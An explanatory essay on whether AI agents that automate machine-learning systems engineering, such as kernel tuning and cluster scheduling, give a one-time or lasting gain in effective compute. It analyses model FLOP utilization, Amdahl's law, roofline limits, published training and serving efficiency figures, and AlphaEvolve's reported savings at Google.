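# Does automating machine learning systems engineering give a one-time efficiency gain or sustained growth in effective compute?

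## What is effective compute, and how does systems engineering change it?

Effective compute measures how much training went into an AI model, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. It equals training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a cluster of chips performs to train the model, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. For example, if a lab needed 10^25 operations to reach a certain level of performance in 2023, and better methods reduce that to 10^24 in 2026, then each operation in 2026 counts as ten operations in 2023.

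Systems engineering makes a given model train or run faster on given hardware. Engineers write kernels (small programs that each perform one operation on a chip), decide how to spread a model over thousands of chips, schedule jobs and track down the faults that stop a run. The work is slow and requires scarce specialists, and AI agents have started to take over parts of it. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes an agent that edits a kernel, checks that the result is still correct, times it, and keeps the edit only if the kernel is more than 1% faster than the previous best. The agent repeats this loop about 40 times an hour.

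No chip can exceed its peak speed, so efficiency gains from systems engineering should eventually run out. But new chips keep arriving, and code tuned for an old chip may run poorly on a new one. Whether automation gives AI developers a one-time jump in effective compute or a lasting increase in its growth depends on which of these facts matters more. To judge that, we need to know how a cluster's time is used.

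### Where the time goes in a training step

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats the same step, each time on a batch of typically 4 to 60 million tokens. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, divides the step into three parts. The forward pass runs the batch through the model to get its predictions, the backward pass works out how each of the model's parameters should change, and the final part updates the parameters.

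Training data has to reach the chips before they can process it. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) timed each phase of training and found that two small image models spent up to 20% of their time loading data while the GPU was idle. Language workloads spent most of their time on GPU computation, and the weight update and synchronization between GPUs took roughly 3–11%.

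An accelerator (a chip built for neural-network arithmetic, such as a GPU or TPU) must move numbers from memory to its arithmetic units before it can compute with them. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, warn that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily run at a tenth of that speed if it spends its time moving parameters. TheSlowdown depends on the computation. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about 2N³ operations but involves only about 3N² numbers, so with large matrices each number is used in many operations and arithmetic speed is the limit. Normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, does only a few operations per number, so memory bandwidth is the limit. The shortest possible time for a computation is the larger of two quotients: operations divided by peak speed, and bytes moved divided by bandwidth.

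Kernel engineers try to get close to that minimum. They choose block sizes that let the chip reuse numbers held in its small, fast on-chip memory, and they fuse several operations into one kernel so that the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to main memory. Matrix multiplications typically take 60–80% of GPU time in large language models, according to Jaber and Jaber, and normalization and similar operations take most of the rest.

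Large models also have to be spread across chips, because they don't fit on one. By Hugging Face's arithmetic, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer data, and an Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 GB. Meta's engineers trained a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s, and in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) they describe four ways of dividing the work:

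- Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices, so chips must exchange partial results inside every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different groups of chips.
- Context parallelism cuts long inputs into segments.
- Data parallelism has groups of chips process different text at the same time and combine their gradients after each step.

All four require communication, and pipelines also add waiting, because later groups of chips sit idle until earlier ones pass work along. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles. For Llama 3's schedule, the ratio of idle time to computing time is (P − 1) / (V × M), where P is the number of chip groups in the pipeline, M is the number of small batches, and V is the number of slices of the model that each group holds. With 8 groups, 32 small batches and one slice per group, the ratio is 7/32, or 22%. Two slices per group halve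 it to 11%. Real schedules have more idle time than the formula predicts when the work is uneven. In *JanusPipe* (2026), a study of models that predict the forces between atoms, bubbles took 21.2% of a step, and a better schedule reduced that only to 19.9%.

Placement matters because links differ so much in speed. In the racks that the AI lab Reflection used to train its model Beam, each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth to its neighbors, counting both directions, but only 400 gigabits per second (0.05 terabytes) to other racks, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out. Reflection therefore kept the heaviest exchanges within a rack. It also overlapped communication with computation, so that chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next. Only the communication that nothing hides makes the step longer. Combining the timing models in *Analyzing Communication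 Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) and *Leto* (2026) gives a rough budget:

step time ≈ computation + exposed communication + pipeline bubbles + weight update

Weeks-long runs also lose time between steps. Beam's pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from raw text, had to recover from failures 103 times in 21.9 days. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step, and the job then took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of full speed. Over the whole period, 77% of the time went into steps that contributed to the final model. That share rose from 73.2% to 92.3% after Reflection relaunched the run with fixes to its alerts, checkpoints and hardware detection. Some of that increase may not be due to the fixes, because the cluster also spent 1.7 days on other jobs.

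### The identity

All of this fits into one product:

effective compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × running time × algorithmic efficiency

The first four factors multiply out to training compute. Beam's pretraining run supplies real numbers for them.

| Factor | Beam's pretraining | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 6,144 GPUs | Money, supply and electric power |
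| Peak speed | 2,250 trillion operations per second per GPU | Chip design and number format |
| Utilization | 18% on average, 21% in steady running | Systems engineering |
| Running time | 16.9 productive days out of 21.9 | The training schedule, and systems engineering through fault recovery |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1, if Beam itself is the reference | Architecture, training method and data |

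Utilization here means model FLOP utilization, or MFU (a FLOP is one floating-point operation):

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of chips × peak operations per second)

We can estimate Beam's MFU from the run's totals. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 140 billion operations. The run processed 23.8 trillion tokens in 16.9 productive days, or about 16.3 million tokens per second, which required 2.3 × 10^18 useful operations per second. The 6,144 GPUs have a combined peak of 1.38 × 10^19 operations per second, so the MFU is about 17%, close to the 18% that Reflection reports.

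MaxText's *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source training code, shows that MFU also equals the theoretically optimal step time divided by the measured one. A job at 25% MFU could therefore run at most four times faster, though according to the same page, 100% can't be reached in practice.

MFU counts only the operations that the model itself requires. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, and MFU excludes that repeated work. This seems right, since the aim is to finish training, not to keep the chip busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that standard monitoring can show a GPU as fully occupied while its MFU is low because it is waiting on memory.

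MFU depends on how operations are counted and which peak speed is used, so it is easy to compare runs incorrectly. MaxText used to count attention (the operation that relates each token to others in the text) as if it related every token to every other one, when each token needs only those before it. At a length of 128,000 tokens, where attention can make up about 90% of all operations, correcting this nearly halves the reported MFU without changing training speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides by the chip's peak for the 16-bit BF16 format even when much of the arithmetic runs in the faster 4-bit FP4 format, so its percentage tracks training speed but is a poor measure of how busy the FP4 circuits are.

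A low MFU on a new chip can also yield more useful operations per second than a high MFU on an old one. Meta reported 41% for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or 400 trillion useful operations per second per GPU. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion. Beam's MFU was about half of Meta's, at 21%, but its newer chip has a peak of 2,250 trillion, so each GPU performed 473 trillion useful operations per second.

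Systems engineering mainly affects utilization and partly affects running time. For a fixed model and a fixed amount of training text, faster code ends the run sooner but adds no effective compute. Effective compute grows when the developer uses the time saved for more training or another run.

### Where "compute" ends and "software" begins

Much of the literature on software progress leaves out faster kernels, even though they are software. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave an early estimate of growth in effective compute. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase. Their efficiency measure counts operations, and they note that it misses better kernels, higher GPU utilization and lower-precision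 arithmetic. Such gains could enter the product only through the compute term.

Another of their examples shows how much the boundary can matter. The number of operations needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, fell by a factor of 10, while the dollar cost fell by a factor of 184. The drop in dollar cost also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and higher utilization. Nobody has separated these effects, so the gap between the two figures is only a loose upper bound on what systems engineering contributed.

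Epoch AI, a research institute, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. It uses "software progress" to mean better algorithms and data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists architectures, optimizers, learning-rate schedules and the balance between parameters and data as sources of algorithmic progress. A kernel that performs the same calculation faster is neither software progress nor algorithmic progress in these senses.

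Some changes involve both systems engineering and algorithms. Reflection changed Beam's architecture by reducing the size of its attention heads from 256 to 128, partly because more of the available kernels supported the smaller size, and saw no loss of quality. Lower-precision formats raise peak speed but can reduce accuracy, which would show up as lower algorithmic efficiency.

The algorithmic factor is also much harder to estimate than the others. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a newer guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Any such figure depends on how performance is measured, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adds that one innovation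 may save far more compute in large models than in small ones. The factors therefore aren't fully independent, since a systems gain that lets a lab train at a larger scale may also make its existing algorithms appear more efficient.

### Why a faster kernel rarely means an equally faster job

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when one part of a job gets faster. If that part took a fraction f of the original time and now runs s times faster, then

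overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If a kernel uses 60% of a job's running time, making it 1.5 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 1.25. The same improvement to a kernel that uses 5% of the time speeds up the job by a factor of 1.017. (Jaber and Jaber print 1.03, but their formula gives 1.017.) Even an infinitely fast replacement for the 5% kernel would speed up the job by a factor of only 1.05.

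Under this law, repeated gains also shrink. After the first improvement, the kernel that originally took 60% of the time takes only half of the remaining time, so another 1.5-fold speedup of the kernel makes the whole job run 1.20 times as fast, and a third makes it run 1.15 times as fast. The total speedup cannot exceed 2.5-fold unless engineers also speed up the work that took the other 40% of the original time.

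Amdahl's law assumes that the parts run one after another, but in a modern cluster they overlap. One of Beam's normalization kernels occupied so many of the GPU's processing units that too few were left for communication running at the same time. Reflection replaced it with a faster kernel that also left room for communication, and the step time fell by 10%. Measuring only the old kernel's running time would have missed the delay it caused elsewhere. Benchmarks that time kernels in isolation can therefore underestimate the overall speedup from a faster kernel, although they more often overestimate it.

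### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect multiplies effective compute by a fixed factor and leaves its later growth rate unchanged. A growth effect keeps the growth rate higher year after year. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute would triple every year without automation. In the second row below, automated engineering gives a single 1.5-fold gain in year 1, and in the third it gives an extra 10% every year.

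| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without automation | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |
| Level effect | 1 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 40.5 | 121.5 | 364.5 |
| Growth effect | 1 | 3.3 | 10.9 | 35.9 | 118.6 | 391.4 |

The single gain puts developers a little over four months ahead of the original path, and they keep that lead without extending it. The yearly 10% gain has a smaller effect at first, but it overtakes the single gain in year 5 and keeps pulling further ahead. Early data can mislead badly because the level effect looks like a dramatic acceleration between years 0 and 1, and it becomes clear only in the following years that growth has gone back to tripling. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, which on its own is a level effect of about 1.01.

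Because effective compute is the product of the five factors, its growth rate (in logarithms) is the sum of their growth rates. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so raising it can't contribute to growth forever. Systems engineering can keep delivering gains only if something repeatedly lowers utilization, as new chips might, or if the work also improves one of the other factors.

Recurring gains still might not raise the growth rate of effective compute. Human engineers already tune kernels and clusters, and the historical trend includes their gains. If agents take over that work and deliver the same improvement each year, the engineering gets cheaper but the growth rate stays the same. To sustain faster growth, automation has to keep delivering larger annual gains than human engineers did.

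## How far below the hardware's limits do training and serving run?

Most large training runs use between a fifth and two fifths of their chips' peak speed. For a job at utilization u, the definition of MFU implies

maximum speedup = 1 / u

as long as the chips, the model and the number format stay the same. A job at 40% could run up to 2.5 times faster, and a job at 20% up to 5 times faster. Beam's pretraining reached 21% in steady running, which gives a bound of 4.8. Reflection could have gained a further factor of at most 1.3 by recovering the days that the run lost to failures and other jobs.

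No job can get all of this, because better software can't remove every cause of lost speed.

### Why 100% is out of reach

Memory bandwidth is one cause. Engineers use the roofline model, which Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*, credit to a 2009 paper by Williams and colleagues, to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a kernel:

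attainable speed = the lower of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

*NanoFlow* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists the H100's 16-bit peak as 989 trillion operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 3,352 gigabytes per second. A kernel must therefore do at least 295 operations for every byte it moves (989 trillion divided by 3,352 billion) to reach peak speed.

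Multiplying two N × N matrices of 16-bit numbers performs at most N/3 operations per byte moved to or from memory. With N = 4,096, that is 1,365 operations per byte, and the H100's arithmetic speed is the limit. With N = 256, it is only 85, and memory bandwidth keeps the H100 to at most 29% of its peak arithmetic speed, however good the kernel is. Normalization stays below about 1% of that peak.

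Power and heat limit the achievable speed for large matrices too. The H100's peak speed assumes that its matrix units run at 1,830 MHz. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia report that the clock averaged only 1,352 MHz when they ran a large 16-bit matrix multiplication continuously. The chip slows down to stay within its power and temperature limits. At that clock speed, even a perfect kernel would reach just 74% of peak. When they ran nothing but matrix multiplications on the newer GB200 for 50 minutes, the hardware counters showed about 55% utilization.

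Kernels also cut matrices into fixed-size blocks and pad incomplete blocks with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding increases the number of operations by 2–3% on average for large matrices whose dimensions are multiples of 128.

Once a job runs on many chips, they lose time exchanging data and waiting for each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the overhead at about 10–15% for communication on 64 GPUs, and 15–25% for pipeline bubbles (idle time between pipeline stages) with four groups of chips. These figures are rough, but the estimate for bubbles fits the formula for Llama 3's schedule. With four groups and one slice of the model in each, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 3/M, where M is the number of small batches, so 12 to 20 batches give 15–25%. Engineers can reduce the idle time by splitting the work into more batches, until the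 batches become too small to keep the matrix units busy. According to the same guide, placing a 512-GPU job on randomly chosen machines can make it two to three times slower.

Uneven load also leaves chips idle in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. If the experts sit on different chips and one chip receives 30% more tokens than average, the others have to wait for it, and the average chip is busy for only 77% of that part of the step.

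Mixed hardware causes similar waiting. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX tried to link its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites but ran into slow connections and mismatched chips. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* adds that the older chips forced the faster ones to wait. It also reports that The Information put utilization at Colossus at about 11%, compared with 40% at rival labs. The 11% figure is second-hand, so I wouldn't put much weight on it, but it would mean a bound of about 9.

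A rough calculation shows how ordinary losses can add up to a typical MFU. Suppose that the clock runs at 74% of its rated speed, padding wastes 3% of the arithmetic, chips spend 30% of the step communicating or waiting, and matrix multiplications take 80% of the remaining time. Then

0.74 × 0.97 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.40

If engineers eliminated all the waiting and all the time spent outside matrix multiplication, the job would still reach only 72% utilization. It would run 1.8 times faster, rather than the 2.5 times suggested by the simple bound, 1/u. The real ceiling could be somewhat higher, because a kernel that uses less energy per operation lets the clock run faster. But 1/u still overstates what engineers can expect to gain on a well-run job.

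### The published record

Google's 2022 PaLM paper introduced MFU and estimated it for several earlier models, including OpenAI's GPT-3. Other developers have since reported it for their own runs, or published enough detail for us to calculate it. The figure for MegaScale, ByteDance's training system, comes from a test with a 175-billion-parameter model. Dense models use all their parameters for every token, while sparse ones, such as MoE models, use only some.

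| Model | Type | Chips | Format of the peak speed | Utilization | Useful operations per chip (trillions per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Dense | V100 | 16-bit | 21% | 27 |
| PaLM (2022) | Dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% | 127 |
| MegaScale test (2024) | Dense | 12,288 A100 | 16-bit | 55% | 172 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Dense | 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 41% | 400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Sparse | 2,048 H800 | 16-bit / FP8 | 35% / 17% | 343 |
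| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | Sparse | About 32,000 GPUs | 16-bit / FP8 | 39% / 20% | 390 |
| Beam (2026) | Sparse | 6,144 GPUs | 16-bit | 21% | 473 |

Utilization more than doubled between GPT-3 and MegaScale, then fell. Useful speed per chip mostly kept rising, because peak speed grew faster than utilization declined. From Llama 3 to Beam, however, peak speed per chip rose 2.3-fold, while useful speed rose only 1.2-fold.

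Developers choose which runs to write about, and specialists tune those runs carefully, so everyday jobs probably run less efficiently. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of Nvidia's own clusters and found that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35–50% considered healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU.

They also examined 608 jobs that one research group ran on H100s in 2025. The average MFU was 25.1%, which was too high because the training software had miscounted the operations in 82 of the jobs. For one MoE job on 288 GPUs, the software calculated an MFU of 54%, but the correct figure was 18%. It had counted operations as if the experts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, when the model first compressed these to 512. The 65 jobs on 288 GPUs averaged 40%, and the other jobs averaged about 23%.

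Some of the waste was easy to fix. A robotics model was training on 256 H100s with a debugging option left on, which made the GPUs run a check with each other through their slower host processors before every exchange. Removing the option raised utilization 2.5-fold. Specialists would not normally examine an experiment like this, but an AI agent could do so cheaply. Ordinary jobs may therefore gain more from automation than flagship runs, although faster experiments increase a flagship model's effective compute only indirectly.

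### Is training utilization really about 20%?

Dan Fu, who leads kernel research at the cloud company Together AI, has argued that the industry badly underuses its chips. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% MFU, and that serving often reaches only single-digit MFU.

We can check the training figure against the DeepSeek-V3 technical report, which gives 37 billion parameters used per token, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 343 trillion per second for each GPU. The true number is a little higher because this count leaves out part of the work in attention. DeepSeek's H800 GPUs have the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so the training run reached 35% of the 16-bit peak.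 It reached 17% of the peak for the 8-bit format FP8, which is twice the 16-bit peak.

Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth. If those GPUs were H100s, which Meta used for its smaller Llama 4 models, that's 39% of the 16-bit peak and 20% of the FP8 peak.

So Fu's figure is about right if we divide by the FP8 peak, which is reasonable because both developers did much of their arithmetic in FP8. But using the FP8 peak makes the comparison with older runs misleading. Llama 3's 41% looks twice as good as Llama 4's 20%, even though each GPU did almost the same amount of useful work per second in both runs.

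The bound, 1/u, also depends on which peak is used. For DeepSeek-V3, it is 2.9 with the 16-bit peak and 5.8 with the FP8 peak. The right value for the run as DeepSeek designed it lies between the two, because some of its operations needed more precision than FP8 offers. Beam is a clearer example of low utilization because its 21% is a share of the 16-bit peak.

### Larger clusters and sparser models

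Clusters, chips and models all changed at once, so the table doesn't show why utilization fell. Comparisons within a single project are more useful. For Llama 3, Meta measured 43% utilization on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. It kept the total batch the same, so each group of GPUs had less text to process between exchanges. Doubling the cluster thus reduced the speed per GPU by about 5%.

Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, report a similarly small loss of efficiency over a wider range. They scaled training of a 220-billion-parameter MoE model from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles on Intel's chips in the Aurora supercomputer and kept around 90% of the original efficiency. This shows that a job can keep most of its utilization through a 32-fold expansion, but a job that scales well can still be inefficient at every size.

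*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) is more pessimistic. It studied sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only part of the model and fetches the rest from other chips when needed. Communication came to dominate at large scale, regardless of model size, and the problem was worse on newer chips. When chips compute faster, less communication can happen during the computation, so the network has to improve at the same pace. The study also found that other ways of dividing the model became competitive at this scale, which suggests that engineers can avoid some of the loss by switching to them.

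Average MFU did not fall steadily as the Nvidia jobs got larger. It was 24% on 512 GPUs, 35% on 1,024, 12% on 1,536, 24% on 2,944 and 14% on 5,888. Leaving out the 288-GPU group, it was about 20% for jobs above 1,024 GPUs and 24% for the smaller ones. The jobs trained different models, so I think this is weak evidence that size matters and good evidence that other factors matter more.

Sparsity is probably one of those things. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, explains why. A larger dense model needs more GPUs to hold it, but it also gives them more arithmetic to do, so communication doesn't take up a growing share of each training step. Adding experts to a sparse model increases the memory it needs but barely changes the arithmetic per token, so the model has to be spread over more GPUs and there's less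 computation to overlap with communication.

Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them per token. At Hugging Face's estimate of 16 bytes per parameter, training it requires about 8,000 GB of memory, as much as training a dense model of the same total size. The dense model would do 21 times as much arithmetic per token.

MFU seems to fall as inputs get longer. After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam on longer inputs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 13.7% at a length of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. At 7.7%, better use of the same hardware could speed up training by at most a factor of about 13.

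Developers accept low utilization in sparse models because these need fewer operations to reach a given quality. The hardware time that a run needs is proportional to

operations required / MFU

so a design that needs 30% fewer operations gains nothing if its MFU is also 30% lower. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compared several MoE designs on 64 GPUs. A model with 5.6 billion active parameters learned more per operation for much of the training than one with 7 to 8.5 billion. But the designs differed enough in MFU to change which one was best for a given amount of hardware time.

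Sparse models have raised algorithmic efficiency but lowered hardware utilization, so the low MFU of recent runs is partly a side effect of algorithmic progress. This leaves systems engineers more room for improvement than they had with dense models in 2024. An agent that speeds up communication in sparse models would recover some of the lost utilization.

### Serving is a different problem

A model serves users in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which is similar to the forward pass in training. In decode, it generates one token at a time, and it must load its weights from memory again for each one.

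Under the roofline model, an H100 needs to process 295 requests at once during decode before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip does two operations with it for each request in the batch (a multiplication and an addition), so the number of operations per byte equals the number of requests. With 32 requests, the chip can reach at most about 11% of its peak, and with one request, about 0.3%.

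The single-digit MFU that Fu describes in serving may thus be close to the hardware limit. A server that decodes for 32 users at 5% MFU could run at most 2.2 times faster at that batch size, although 1/u would give 20. The operator could raise the limit by putting more requests in each batch, but only if enough users are waiting and they can tolerate slower replies.

Larger batches don't help with attention during decode. For each token the model generates, attention has to load the stored results for all the earlier tokens in that conversation, and no other request can share them. Zhu and colleagues analyzed one batch of 2,048 tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on eight A100s. Attention during decode took 3.7 trillion operations and moved 462 GB, or about 8 operations per byte. The arithmetic needed 1.5 milliseconds, while the memory traffic needed 29 milliseconds.

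They argue that serving as a whole is nevertheless limited by arithmetic, at least with large batches. They estimate that the whole batch needed 114 milliseconds of arithmetic, 45 of memory traffic and 31 of communication between GPUs, so it would take 114 milliseconds if the three overlapped perfectly. The measured times of the individual operations add up to 225 milliseconds, because existing software ran them one after another and left the arithmetic units idle whenever memory or the network was busy.

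Widely used serving engines (the software that handles requests to a model) reach about 22–38% of their theoretically optimal throughput, according to *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which cites *NanoFlow* for this widely repeated claim. *NanoFlow* reports this result for three engines serving Llama 2 70B in a 16-bit format on eight A100s, with a large supply of requests and no deadline for replies. vLLM reached 22.0% of the optimum, DeepSpeed-FastGen 22.9% and TensorRT-LLM 37.8%. The engines were 2024 versions, so the figures are weak evidence of how the same software performs on newer chips in 2026.

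"Optimal" here has a specific meaning:

optimal tokens per second per GPU = operations per second / (2 × number of parameters)

For operations per second, Zhu and colleagues used the fastest matrix multiplication they could measure rather than the chip's official peak. They list a measured speed of 280 trillion, which should give an optimum of 2,000 tokens per second, but they report 1,857. With an optimum of 2,000, the range becomes 20–35%. With the A100's official peak of 312 trillion, it becomes 18–31%.

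Zhu and colleagues recovered a good part of this gap with an engine called NanoFlow. It splits each batch into smaller ones so that the GPU can do arithmetic for one while it loads data from memory or communicates for another. An automatic search for a good schedule took about ten minutes. With Llama 2 70B, NanoFlow reached 68.5% of the optimum in the best case, 1.8 times the share that TensorRT-LLM achieved. It reached 50–72% with other models.

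Overlapping the work made the engine only 1.17 times faster than a version that processed everything in sequence, after accounting for the 13.2% slowdown from splitting the batches. Both versions used the same kernels and request scheduling, so these, rather than overlap, probably explain most of the advantage over the older engines. If that's right, much of the lost speed was due to ordinary engineering problems of the kind that agents can now attempt to solve.

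The remaining room for improvement varies widely between workloads. For 16 newer serving tasks, Wu and colleagues calculated limits that also account for memory and scheduling, and the developers' recommended setups reached between 2% and 70% of those limits.

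## What have automated optimizers saved in production?

Google's best-known saving from an automated optimizer is a 1% cut in training time for its Gemini models. Meta, OpenAI and some of Google's customers have since reported larger gains, including a doubling of training speed. The companies measured all these gains themselves and started from very different code, so the percentages are hard to compare.

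### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind agent behind the 1% cut, improves programs by trial and error. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
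2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes to the parent's code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score and can become a parent itself.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, because the better programs supply the material for the next round. In the 2025 version, the small, fast model Gemini 2.0 Flash produced most of the candidates, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. Candidates first go through tests that need little compute, so that faulty programs don't use up time on more demanding ones.

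Novikov and colleagues got clearly worse results on two mathematical problems when they removed the evolution by giving the language model the same starting program every time.

The method works only where a computer can score the result. A computer can score a kernel by timing it and comparing its output with the original kernel's.

### One kernel and 1% of training time

The 1% cut came from changing how one matrix-multiplication kernel splits large matrices into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the other operations fused into the kernel. Google's engineers had written a rule that chose tile sizes for any shape. AlphaEvolve rewrote this rule and timed each version on real TPUs. It changed only the tiling, not the mathematical operation, so the kernel stayed correct.

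Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, tuned the rule on half of them and tested it on the other half to check that it worked on shapes not used in tuning. Compared with the experts' rule, the new one made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google has put it into production.

We can work out from these two numbers how much of the training time the kernel took. Call that share f. If "23% faster" means that the kernel runs at 1.23 times its old speed, then

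f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so f ≈ 5.3%

If it means that the kernel takes 23% less time, then

f × 0.23 = 0.01, so f ≈ 4.3%

Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have saved only about 4–5% of training time. This estimate is rough because Google rounded the reported saving to about 1%. The true saving could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share of training time between 2% and 8%. Achieving the same percentage speedup in the kernel again would save about 0.8% of training time, since the kernel now takes up less of the total.

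Matrix multiplications usually take 60–80% of GPU time in language models, according to Jaber and Jaber, so this kernel probably handles a small part of Gemini's matrix multiplication. If AlphaEvolve could make all of it 1.23 times faster, training time would fall by 11–15%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because Google had reason to start with a kernel that looked improvable.

The search also uses compute. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from the language model and can use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate each candidate. A 1% saving on DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would have been about 27,000 GPU-hours. To save more compute than it used in one run of that size, a search over 5,000 candidates would have to use less than about 5 GPU-hours on each. Timing a kernel should take far less than that, so Google's search very likely saved more compute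 than it used. A search that had to run a large training job for every candidate might not.

### Job scheduling and attention

Borg, the system that manages Google's clusters, decides which machine runs each job. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if most of its processors are free, and engineers call this unusable capacity stranded. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg was using and found a new one for ranking machines:

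score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favors machines with higher scores. If the job would take half of a machine's free processor capacity and half of its free memory, the machine scores −3. If it would take 90% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory, the machine scores about −10, because most of the free memory would remain, with little processor capacity left to use it.

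Google tested candidate rules in a simulator built from historical workloads, then tried the best one on recent data that the search hadn't used. After deployment, measurements across Google's machines confirmed the simulator's results. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the white paper, the rule had been in production for over a year and "continuously recovers" an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This is a one-time gain that does not compound, so after five years the rule still multiplies capacity by 1.007, not by 1.007^5 = 1.035. If Google doubles its number of machines, the recovered capacity doubles too, but it remains 0.7% of the total. The share could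 shrink if the mix of jobs changes, since AlphaEvolve fitted the rule to Google's existing workloads.

The 0.7% may also add little to training compute. The rule accounts for only processors and memory, and Google doesn't report how much of the recovered capacity is in accelerators or is used for AI training.

Google's largest percentage gain came from an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention. AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code that Google's compiler had generated and already heavily optimized for a model served on GPUs. Engineers rarely edit such code by hand. The kernel became 32% faster (the announcement gives "up to 32.5%"), and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. AlphaEvolve checked each change against the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

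This result covers one configuration of one model. Google doesn't report the effect on total serving time or say that it deployed the new code, so the result is better evidence of AlphaEvolve's capabilities than of savings in production.

### A year later

Google DeepMind's May follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the agent as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool in TPU design. AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache (a small, fast store for data in frequent use). In Google's Spanner database, it cut the amount of data written to storage, relative to the amount requested, by 20%. Insights from its work on compilers reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

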